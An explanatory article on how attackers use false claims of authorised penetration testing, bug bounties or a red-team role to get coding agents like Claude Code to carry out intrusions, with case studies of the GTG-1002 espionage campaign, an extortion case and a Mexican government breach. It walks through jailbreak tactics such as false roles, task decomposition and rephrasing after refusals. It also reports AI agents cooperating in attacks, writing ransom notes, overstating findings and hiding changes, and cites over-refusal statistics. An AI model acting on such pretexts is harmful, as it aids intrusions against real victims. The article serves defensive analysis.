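# The authorised penetration testing pretext: how attackers get coding models to cooperate, and what has been done about it

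## Authorised security testing and how models are trained to refuse

Attackers use the authorised penetration testing pretext to get help breaking into computer systems from AI models that can write code and run commands. They falsely tell the model that the system's owner has agreed to the attack, or that the system is only a practice target. Security professionals are routinely paid to attack systems with permission, and they ask models for much the same help, so a developer who trained a model to refuse every such request would lose them as users. Attackers have used the pretext in real intrusions, and the first large reported case is the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of September 2025.

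### Kinds of authorised testing

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, made with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) describe testers who launch real attacks on real systems and data, using common attackers' tools, in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for the US standards institute NIST. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses, since several small flaws together can give more access than any one of them. The work can damage the system or knock it offline, and experienced testers can reduce that risk but not remove it. Several definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* add that testers work under specific constraints, which a description of the techniques leaves out.

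A red team is a group that an organisation hires or assigns to act as an attacker against it. NIST's *red team* entry includes authorisation in the definition. Red team exercises usually cover more than penetration tests do. According to US government control text that ATO Pathways reproduces, they include attempts to trick staff by email, by telephone or in conversation as well as technical attacks, because they test how well the whole organisation defends itself.

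Attackers also use the names of two other arrangements, bug bounties and capture-the-flag exercises, as pretexts. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. Researchers don't sign individual contracts in advance; the rules give them permission to test, but only on the listed systems and with the listed methods. A capture-the-flag exercise (CTF) is a security contest or practice task in which players attack systems that the organisers own and built as targets, so there is no victim. The "flag" is typically a hidden piece of text that players produce to prove they got in.

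### What makes a test lawful

Whether accessing a computer is a crime depends mostly on permission and little on technique. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of *Title 18* as published by govinfo, punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains various kinds of information. Exceeding authorised access means using permitted access to a computer to get information that the permission does not cover. Attempts are also punishable. The law review article *Cybercrime's Scope* found that all the US computer misuse statutes share the element of access without authorisation and add further conditions to it. The opening description of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* also refers to "unauthorised access". The Record reported in May 2026 that the government had put a reform of the Act on its legislative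 agenda, and campaigners want that reform to include a defence for good-faith researchers.

In 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test or fix a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. Under the policy, calling something research is no "free pass" for a person acting in bad faith, such as someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owner. Prosecutors can consider what the person did with the results, which don't exist yet when a model has to decide whether to help.

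In practice, authorisation (the system owner's permission for a test) is a document. Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The planning phase involves no testing; it produces management's recorded approval and a set of rules. The rules set the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the authorisation covers. They list the network addresses that testers may attack and those they may not, such as the address of a payroll database that the organisation cannot risk losing, and they state which activities the owner permits and prohibits. If part of the network belongs to another company, that company usually must also consent in writing. A tester who wants to depart from the plan needs specific permission, normally written, from whoever signed it.

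During the test, the testers log each command with its time, its target and the name of the person who ran it. Afterwards they write a report that describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends repairs. The log is directly relevant to the pretext because it lets the organisation tell its own testers' actions from those of a real adversary, who may attack during the test.

A simple case shows why anyone needs a log for that. Suppose a person scans a company's server for open ports, which are numbered entry points where programs listen for connections. The scan finds a remote login service, and the person tries to log in with a password that might work. If the plan lists the server's address and permits both steps, this is routine penetration testing. If the owner never agreed to anything, the login is an attempt at unauthorised access, which the US statute punishes whether or not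 the password works. The commands can be identical in both cases, and so can the traces they leave on the server. Scarfone and colleagues advise putting the testers' own network addresses in the plan so that administrators, who may not be able to tell otherwise, can distinguish the test from a malicious attack.

Techniques of this kind are dual use, or useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts cybersecurity requests by how far they lean towards defence or attack, and it places the two steps in the example in different categories. Scanning publicly accessible systems counts as low-risk dual use, while attacks on credentials count as high-risk dual use, as do penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties. Within the high-risk group, Anthropic distinguishes legitimate from harmful work by who is doing it and under what authorisation, neither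 of which is a property of the command itself.

### From advice to action

A coding agent is a language model that writes code and runs commands itself, whereas a chatbot leaves a person to act on its answers. The user typically gives the agent a command line, access to files and often a network connection. The agent chooses each command based on the results of earlier ones, and may run hundreds before it reports to anyone.

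In the earlier example of the server with the open login port, a chatbot that accepts a false story can explain what a port scan does and how to read the output. The user still has to run the scan, notice when the advice is wrong, and spend time on the work. An agent that accepts the same story runs the scan itself, finds the login service and tries the password. If the password works, the unauthorised access has already happened, and a later refusal does not undo it. The user may only have to pick the target and tell the story, so an agent's cooperation can replace skill and labour that advice alone would still require.

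Models also have less chance to reconsider a request during long unattended runs, because they cannot ask clarifying questions or receive human guidance in the middle of a task. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) says this of models deployed as agents in general, which is too strong, since many coding agents can stop and ask the user a question. Asking doesn't help when the user is the one lying, because the user will lie again.

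### Refusal training and safety classifiers

A language model is first trained to predict text, including a great deal of text about breaking into computers. Refusal training then teaches it to decline harmful requests. Campbell and colleagues name two methods for this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that score well on that prediction. If the raters prefer a refusal whenever a request looks harmful, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses a model to do much of the comparing, based on a written set of principles. The same training also rewards the model for being helpful, which can conflict with teaching it to refuse.

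This training produces a learned tendency to refuse rather than a list of banned topics stored in the model, so whether a model refuses a request depends on how the request resembles its training examples. Campbell and colleagues have some evidence of this from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They studied how three models from 2024, all since replaced, answered 2,390 requests from the students for help with defence. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. (The count, made with a text-matching program, includes vague or watered-down answers as well as flat refusals.) The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the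 two groups semantically equivalent, but they describe labelling the whole set by keyword and mention no matched pairs for this comparison, so some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks.

Their other test reveals more about why the models refuse. They trained simple predictors to guess which requests the models would refuse, and scored each by the chance that it ranks a refused request above an answered one. Random guessing would score 0.5. A predictor that saw only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or mentioned authorisation scored 0.572. One that saw an embedding of the whole request, a list of numbers representing its overall meaning, scored 0.827. Refusals in these models seem to have depended much more on general resemblance to harmful material than on particular words. That would explain a fair number of refusals of legitimate requests, because a defender asking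 how a piece of malware survives a reboot sounds very like someone who wants to write it. The result also suggests that changing the story around a request might change the answer, though this experiment does not establish by how much.

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic runs such classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, as one layer of protection among several, with safety training, access controls and later monitoring as the others. A model with refusal training has to both assess a request and be useful, and it can do part of a task or ask what the task is for, whereas a classifier only decides whether text may pass. Its developer can make it stricter without retraining the main model, but this causes more false refusals. A user who has persuaded the main model to cooperate still has to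 get past the classifier. However, the text the classifier reads may also include a claim of permission, and its response depends on how its developer trained it to handle such claims.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as *unusual* ways of prompting, which fits many known ones that use strange formatting or elaborate fiction. The testing pretext is also a jailbreak when it works, but it fits Anthropic's description less well because its wording may be exactly what an honest tester would type.

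### The testing pretext and its three forms

The testing pretext is a false claim that a real attack is authorised testing, bug bounty work or an exercise. It comes in three forms, which attackers can combine.

In one form of the pretext, the attacker falsely claims to be a penetration tester, an employee of a security company or a researcher with a client's consent. In principle, somebody could check this against employment and professional records, and a provider that knows its customers could compare it with what it has on file. But even a real penetration tester may lack authorisation, because they can attack a company that never hired them.

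Attackers also give the model a false role, telling it that it is a member of a red team, for example, or a tool that a security company built to test its clients. Honest operators routinely give models roles like these, because describing a model's job is a normal way to set it up. The false role presents the attack as the model's ordinary duty and implies that it is permitted, and the user may never make an explicit claim about their own identity.

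In the remaining form, the attacker falsely describes the target as a practice system, as their own machine, or as covered by its owner's bug bounty. An attack on a real CTF target would have no victim, so this form makes the request seem harmless as well as authorised. Evidence from the target is also most likely to contradict this form, since a live company's server may hold things that no exercise would contain.

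In all of these, the model sees text and the output of its tools, and it usually cannot check who owns the target or what the owner has agreed to. Human testers are better placed to establish both. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that testers carry a one- or two-page memorandum that states what they may do and names a contact in the organisation's security group for anyone who has doubts. They also tell testers to check public registration records to confirm that the addresses a client lists belong to that client.

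An agent with network access could also look up those records, but it would find only a name, perhaps that of a hosting company, and nothing about whether the owner had agreed to a test. An authorisation letter pasted into the conversation doesn't prove consent, because an attacker can write one. The target's appearance isn't reliable evidence either, because people who design exercises often try to make them look like real companies. Tool output sometimes reveals that a target is real, such as when a supposed practice machine holds data on thousands of actual customers, but by the time an agent can read that data, it has already gained access to the machine.

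## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group of hackers was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' systems. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. That November it published a full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had attacked roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The report does not name any victims or specify which version of Claude the group used.

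The operators had built a software framework around Claude Code and entered the name of a target into it. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, collected passwords, used those to reach further machines, and sorted the data it found. The operators stepped in to approve the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic's web summary of the same title (2025) reports perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical, or hands-on, work of the intrusions.

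### What the operators told Claude

The operators first had to get Claude to cooperate despite its refusal training. Anthropic has given three slightly different accounts of how they did it. According to the full report, they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that they were using it for defensive testing. According to the web summary, they told Claude that it was itself an employee of such a firm. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in its models, gave Congress a looser account in December 2025, writing that the group "in some instances" falsely said it was doing ethical defensive testing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

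Both published accounts describe the pretext as defensive testing, but they differ on whether the operators or Claude supposedly had the testing job. This affects the choice of remedy. If the operators claimed the job for themselves, Anthropic could in principle have asked the account holders to prove where they worked. If they told Claude it had the job, they may have made no claim about themselves to check, and Anthropic would instead have had to ask whether the customer had a legitimate reason to give Claude that role.

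Both versions may be true. The group used many accounts, and Anthropic's full report mentions several "established personas" and describes role-play as the key, which would fit either version. Anthropic published none of the prompts, so outsiders can't settle the question. The case therefore supports the claim that attackers used a testing pretext on Claude Code, but it is poor evidence that Claude trusted its users' credentials.

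Graham's qualification, "in some instances", implies that the operators sometimes got their work done without the pretext, perhaps just by splitting it into small pieces. Anthropic has not said how often they used the pretext, or whether Claude refused the same tasks without it. The pretext was therefore part of a successful attack, but how much it contributed is unknown.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner described the trick as asking the model to help protect against a cyberattack, and Graham agreed that this was part of it. Magaziner thought such a request should be flagged immediately, but that would also flag nearly every honest tester.

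### Small tasks and ordinary tools

The framework divided each attack among sub-agents, separate instances of Claude that each had one narrow job, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing credentials or extracting data from a database. Anthropic says that each task looked legitimate in isolation. The framework tracked the whole attack and combined the results, so no sub-agent needed to be told what its work was for. This technique, called task decomposition, helps attackers avoid refusals because a model can only assess the part of an operation that it sees. Graham added that the group spread the instances over many accounts and routed its traffic through a network that hid its origin.

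Decomposition and the pretext plausibly reinforced each other. A request to test some credentials is ambiguous on its own, and a story about defensive testing makes it look legitimate. Decomposition in turn keeps a sub-agent from seeing evidence against that story, such as the list of 30 unrelated targets the same operators were working on in parallel.

However, this explanation doesn't cover everything in the full report. Anthropic writes that the framework used Claude itself to break attacks into tasks for the sub-agents. If so, at least one instance handled something closer to the whole operation. Some later tasks also fit badly with a test, such as sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. A penetration tester might copy a few records to prove that access was possible, but has no reason to rank a client's secrets by their worth to a spy. The operators may have worded such tasks more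 blandly than Anthropic does, or Claude may by then have had enough signs of a real attack to stop and carried on anyway. Without the prompts, it's hard to say which.

The group's tools were consistent with its claim to be doing authorised penetration testing. It wrote little malware of its own and relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing software, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. Claude reached these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software, and ran commands on machines that the group had set up for penetration testing. Because standard password crackers are normal on a tester's machine, they would not have stood out to Claude as a custom-built spying program might have.

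Claude kept structured notes on the services it had discovered, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack, much as a penetration tester keeps a log and writes a report for the client. The notes let the operators resume an attack after an interruption. Notes of this kind also make it easy for one operator to take over from another, and Anthropic has evidence suggesting that the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

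### False findings, detection and Anthropic's response

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result, which used up some of the time Claude had saved them. Anthropic calls this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it reflects the limits of a 2025 model rather than its safeguards, so it should shrink as models improve.

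According to the full report, the sustained nature of the attack exposed the campaign. Graham testified that Anthropic runs several automated systems to detect suspicious activity, including safety classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which search for patterns typical of malicious code. One of these systems raised an alert, and people then investigated. Graham did not say which one. The alert came within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity.

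Two weeks is quick by the standards of espionage, but the pretext only had to last long enough for the operators to get started. Anthropic says as much: deceiving the model let the group avoid notice for long enough to launch its campaign. Monitoring across an account, or across many accounts, can reveal a pattern that no single conversation contains. It needs some of the pattern to exist first, though, and an agent that works at this speed can do a lot of damage in the meantime. At the peak Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its web summary and corrected this the next day.)

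After the investigation, Anthropic expanded its detection to cover attacks of this type and improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. It also began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early and developing better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. It shared technical details of the attacks with partners, including other leading AI developers. These measures should help Anthropic notice attacks, but neither the full report nor the summary lists a change in how Claude itself responds when someone claims to be testing with permission.

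### The extortion case reported in August 2025

Attackers had already used a testing pretext with Claude Code before GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole sensitive data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Claude Code scanned for vulnerable systems, helped with the intrusions as they happened, analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but were occasionally higher.

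The criminal put the pretext in a configuration file, a text file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads as background to every interaction, so it only had to be written once. In it, the criminal claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts. This resembles the version of the GTG-1002 story in which the operators claimed to work for security firms, since both claims concern the user's own work and authorisation. Anthropic does not mention any effort to hide the wider operation from Claude by splitting it up, and the same file contained detailed attack methods and rules for choosing victims.

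Claude presumably had the cover story in its context when it wrote the ransom notes, even though no security test ends with a ransom note. Anthropic published simulated examples of Claude's working summaries from the case, and in one of them the phrase "security assessment" appears a few lines from an explicit goal of extortion. The examples are reconstructions, so their exact wording is weak evidence. But the ransom notes alone show that Claude kept working after the story had stopped making sense.

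A pretext may matter mostly at the start, with a model that has begun a task tending to continue even when the evidence changes. It could also be that the pretext did little in this case and Claude would have complied without it. Anthropic mentions the cover story in half a sentence and does not report what happened when it was absent, so the case does not favour either explanation.

In response to the earlier case, Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and added another detection method. GTG-1002's first confirmed offensive activity came at most two weeks before its detection in mid-September, so a similar pretext worked again shortly after Anthropic had publicly described the earlier one. The new classifier may not have been finished by then, so this isn't strong evidence that it was ineffective.

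### The dispute over the report

Most of what is publicly known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry on the campaign, but it relies on Anthropic for every technique, so it is not independent confirmation. In Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI*, the cyber analyst Jeremy Kirk accepted that AI will let attackers operate on a greater scale, but wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets. Press accounts don't provide independent confirmation either, and they sometimes add errors. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by reporting at least 30 breaches, but Anthropic reported about 30 targets. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* reports four breaches, which is compatible with Anthropic's "handful".

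The security researcher Daniel Card went further and called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in concluding that AI models are now powerful hacking tools, particularly as it advises security teams in the same report to start using AI for defence. But Anthropic also admits in the report that attackers talked their way past its safeguards, and Graham later repeated the main findings to Congress under oath. The report therefore seems much more likely to be selective or flattering than invented.

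Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This is a decent answer to the worry that nobody outside Anthropic can check anything, but it doesn't help organisations without such an agreement.

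Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. The prompts are the most important omission for anyone studying the pretext. Anthropic could reasonably withhold them, since a prompt that worked on Claude would be useful to the next attacker. But it would reveal very little by reporting how many sessions included a claim of authorised testing, and how often Claude refused with and without one.

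The attribution to China also rests partly on trust, because Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the group used to hide itself, targets in line with known Chinese interests, and working hours that followed the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely watched American model when they could have built something in-house, and suggested they wanted Anthropic to notice them. Naming the wrong country would not affect Anthropic's account of how the operators deceived Claude. Saade's suggestion, if true,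 would matter more, because a group that wanted attention had less reason to make its cover story convincing.

The sharpest disagreement is over how autonomous the operation was. Independent researchers told reporters in late 2025 that the agents they had used could not complete tasks with many steps without human input, and did not automate attacks much better than hacking tools that had existed for decades. Klein conceded to CyberScoop that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". But he claimed that a human operator had been able to do work that would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), from the House Committee on Homeland Security, uses the more cautious phrase "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its heading.

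Some of this disagreement arises because Anthropic has not been consistent about what the 80 to 90 percent figure measures. In the full report it is a share of tactical work, and in the web summary it is a share of the campaign, which would seem to include building the framework and choosing the targets. The full report's two worked examples also allow a comparison by time. Claude works for one to four hours in one and two to six hours in the other, while the operator spends between two and twenty minutes reviewing. If the shorter runs had the shorter reviews, the operator's share is only about 3 to 5 percent of the time. None of these figures includes the weeks or months that the group may have spent on the framework.

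Anthropic's description of the earlier extortion case has also shifted. In August, Klein said in an interview, summarised in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". By November, Anthropic was contrasting GTG-1002 with the extortion case, saying that humans had been very much in the loop in the earlier operation. The statements are compatible if Claude executed the steps and a person directed them, but they make it harder to judge how much autonomy increased between the two cases.

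The critics question how new the attack was, how much Claude did alone and how much Anthropic has proved, but their published objections do not challenge the account of the pretext used to deceive Claude. The human attackers reviewed the work at several points, which made the operation less autonomous but did not protect the targets.

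## The breach of Mexican government agencies

From late December 2025, an attacker used Claude to break into Mexican government systems and copy tax, property and civil records, after telling it the work was for a bug bounty. The Israeli startup Gambit Security discovered the attack when it searched the internet for evidence that hackers had left in public view and found long conversations between the attacker and Claude. Bloomberg reported the case in February 2026 and quoted a transcript from Gambit, in an article that Claims Journal republished. Anthropic published none of the prompts from GTG-1002, so the Mexican transcript is better evidence of how Claude responded to a testing pretext in a real attack.

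Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) is a short account of the breach, published in February. Gambit followed it with a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) separately analyses files from the attacker's server, including Claude logs in Spanish. Both companies say that the attacker claimed to be doing a bug bounty, and that Claude refused at first but later cooperated.

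### The conversation with Claude

The attack began on 27 December. The attacker told Claude to act as an elite hacker taking part in a bug bounty, and asked it to carry out a penetration test on Mexico's federal tax authority. The prompt combined two forms of the pretext by giving the model a false role and falsely claiming that the target's owner had invited the attack. Claude warned the attacker early on that the request looked malicious.

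The attacker then added rules for the work, including an instruction to delete logs (records of activity on a computer) and command history (the commands a user has typed). Claude called these instructions "red flags" and replied that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions", and that a researcher has to document them. The attacker stopped arguing and gave Claude detailed written instructions instead, and Claude began to cooperate.

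The attacker overcame Claude's refusals within 40 minutes, but accounts differ on what that time covers. According to Gambit's February post, the attacker needed 40 minutes to get past the initial refusals and pass as a legitimate penetration tester. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), another security company's summary of the April report, counts 40 minutes from Claude's initial refusal to the moment the attacker could run code on a live government server. If SOCRadar is right, persuading Claude took less than 40 minutes, since the interval also includes the technical work of getting in.

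Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote that throughout the campaign Claude refused some requests, questioned whether operations were legitimate and asked for evidence of authorisation. Anthropic also told Bloomberg that Claude occasionally refused requests once the attack was under way. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* reports that the attacker rephrased those requests. The refusals count against Oasis's explanation that Claude's safeguards became subordinate to the false role once Claude had accepted it, because a model in that state would have had little reason to keep asking for proof of permission.

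It's also unclear how much the bug bounty claim contributed. Claude objected after the attacker made the claim, and cooperated only when the attacker changed approach. Oasis emphasises repeated changes to the scenario, Bloomberg emphasises the written instructions, and Anthropic said that the attacker kept probing until something worked. The logs show the order of these events, but nobody has reported rerunning the conversation with one element removed to test which one led Claude to cooperate.

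### Why log deletion was a good reason to refuse

Honest testers also scan servers and try passwords, so a request for either is weak evidence of bad intent. Attackers are much more likely than honest testers to ask a model to delete logs, so a model that objects to this will catch some attackers while turning away few honest users. The 2024 models that Campbell and colleagues studied did much worse, often refusing legitimate requests that merely contained attack vocabulary.

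Bug bounty researchers have reason to keep records because organisations pay them for a report, which has to explain the flaw well enough for someone else to confirm and fix it. Deleting the target's logs makes even less sense in an authorised test, since the owner may need them to distinguish the tester's activity from a real intruder's.

Some honest work comes close to this. A red team may try to avoid detection, because its client wants to know whether the defenders would notice an attack, and testers normally remove their tools when they finish. But they still keep their own record for the client, and the attacker in this case claimed to be doing a bug bounty, not a red team exercise. Claude only had to compare the instructions with the story to see the contradiction, without knowing who the user was or whether the tax authority had agreed to anything. That makes this a promising kind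 of contradiction to train models to notice.

Claude could also have asked for the bounty programme's rules, which are public, so a real participant could point to them. But even a real programme or a real record of bounty payments would not show that a particular attack was authorised. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an attacker claims to have collected legitimate bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

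The attacker's later actions contradicted the bug bounty story more strongly than the log deletion had, but by then Claude had already helped the attacker get in. The attacker moved from the tax authority to state governments and a city water utility, and one owner's bounty cannot authorise attacks on another's systems. The attacker also copied records in bulk, although a few would have been enough to prove a flaw. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said that the attacker asked Claude where else government identities could be found. A researcher reporting a flaw would not need more identities.

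### Why the refusal did not stop the attacker

Claude's early refusals delayed the attacker by about 40 minutes at most. When Claude objected to deleting logs, it explained why, which revealed the part of the story that had failed. Such explanations help honest users who have phrased a request badly, but they can also show dishonest users what to change.

The attacker could also try as often as necessary. If a model refuses nine attempts in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker will need ten attempts on average to succeed, which may take less than an hour. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer.

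SOCRadar counts 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions. A new session with a coding agent normally starts without the earlier conversation unless the user or the software supplies it, so any suspicion Claude formed in one session would not automatically carry over to the next. Claude also failed to apply its own reasoning consistently. It told the attacker that legitimate researchers don't hide their actions, but SOCRadar describes a later episode in which Claude helped conceal changes it had made to a victim's server.

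A refusal inside a conversation also leaves the account open unless some other system acts on it. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This wording suggests that Gambit alerted Anthropic to the campaign, although Anthropic may have noticed some of it earlier. Bloomberg reported that the activity lasted roughly a month, while SOCRadar says it continued until mid-February 2026. Anthropic's own monitoring had caught GTG-1002 within two weeks.

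Anthropic also said that it feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude so that the model can learn from them, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, includes probes that can disrupt misuse. These probes are small detectors that monitor a model's internal activity while it works. They could in principle react to an attack even after a user has persuaded the model to help, which would address the weakness in this case better than improving the wording of refusals.

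The attacker also used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI. A custom program sent it data from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers, and GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports on what the servers ran and which credentials they held. The attacker then gave these findings to Claude. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, attributes a program with the same name and about the same length as the one Hackread describes entirely to Claude. If the two are the same program, Claude wrote the tool that sent the data to GPT-4.1.

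OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its usage policies, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports. OpenAI may have meant only requests that were openly about hacking. A request to summarise a server's configuration looks like ordinary system administration, so the attacker may not have needed a cover story to get GPT-4.1 to comply.

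Banning accounts may not have ended the activity. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked a group of attacks on Mexican organisations and found that the attackers' infrastructure was still active in June 2026. One server address in its records, dated 27 February, matches the server Oasis had analysed. Different people can rent the same server at different times, so the match does not prove that the same attacker continued. Whoever ran the later attacks had set up a chat interface that can connect to several companies' models, which would make it easy to switch models after a refusal or a ban.

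### The reported losses and the denials

Bloomberg reported that the losses totalled 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The losses below come from SOCRadar's summary of the April report. The responses come from Claims Journal, except for the tax authority's, which SC Media reported.

| Organisation | Reported loss | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | Dismissed the report |
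| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property owner records | No immediate comment |
| Jalisco | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records | Had identified no unauthorised access |
| Michoacán | 2.28 million property records | No immediate comment |
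| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 bid records | No immediate comment |
| Tamaulipas | Intrusion into the system that manages user accounts | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City health department | Intrusion into an email server | None reported |

Reports differ slightly on the number of victims. Bloomberg named the first eight organisations in the table, while Gambit's February post gave a total of nine. In early March, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) reported at least ten agencies, including a financial institution. The April report again gave a total of nine.

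The record counts need more caution. Gambit's February post describes the tax records as 195 million "identities", but Mexico has only about 130 million people. A tax register also covers companies and may contain old or duplicate entries, so the figure could be a count of records but not of living people. If the whole 150 gigabytes consisted of those records, each would average less than 800 bytes, enough for a name, a tax number and an address but not for a full tax file. The same post lists 295 civil records, compared with about 220 million in April. Gambit may have left out the word "million" in February or found far more data later. SOCRadar distinguishes the 13,800 electoral institute records that the attacker copied from the tens of millions that Gambit estimates were accessible.

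The agencies' denials are fairly weak evidence against a breach. The electoral institute said it had not identified any unauthorised access in recent months, but an attacker who wants logs deleted is trying to keep such access from being identified. Jalisco's government said only federal networks had been affected, which conflicts with the federal tax authority's denial. Mexican officials had said in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, though Bloomberg could not establish whether they meant this attack.

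Oasis found copied databases, credentials and extraction scripts on the attacker's server. The targets it lists include systems related to tax administration, civil registries, Michoacán and Tamaulipas. Oasis doesn't name Jalisco or the electoral institute, so its findings are little help in assessing their denials. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the water utility intrusion and concluded that the attacker had significantly compromised the utility's office network. Gambit had asked Dragos for help, so this was a second expert opinion on Gambit's evidence, not an independent discovery.

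### What the logs show and what Gambit infers

The recovered files are good evidence of what the attacker typed, how Claude answered and which commands it ran. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) therefore contrasts the case with GTG-1002, where independent researchers disputed an account that came without technical indicators. According to SOCRadar, the 1,088 prompts led Claude to execute 5,317 commands (about five per prompt), and Claude generated around 75% of the commands that the attacker ran remotely. The attacker was therefore much more involved than the GTG-1002 operators, who made perhaps four to six major decisions per campaign, and Claude had many more chances to reconsider.

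The logs are weaker evidence of who wrote the prompts. In February Gambit described a small group of individuals, but SOCRadar's and Hackread's summaries of the April report refer to a single attacker. Gambit doesn't think a foreign government was involved, and Check Point calls the attack financially motivated. Gambit told Bloomberg it wasn't clear what the attacker had done with the identities, if anything. The attacker built a system for forging tax certificates, which makes fraud a plausible motive but doesn't show that any took place.

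In its February post, Gambit also infers that AI gives a motivated individual "the operational leverage of a nation-state" and that no amount of spending on prevention would have made the attack impossible. Gambit announced $61 million in funding alongside this research, and the post promotes recovery from attacks over prevention, so it stood to benefit from both claims. But Gambit also reported that the attacker had compromised several of the victims by manual methods, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and SOCRadar lists outdated software and reused passwords among the weaknesses that let the attacker in. There is no record of the same person attacking the same agencies without Claude, so the logs can't be used to determine how many would have been breached anyway.

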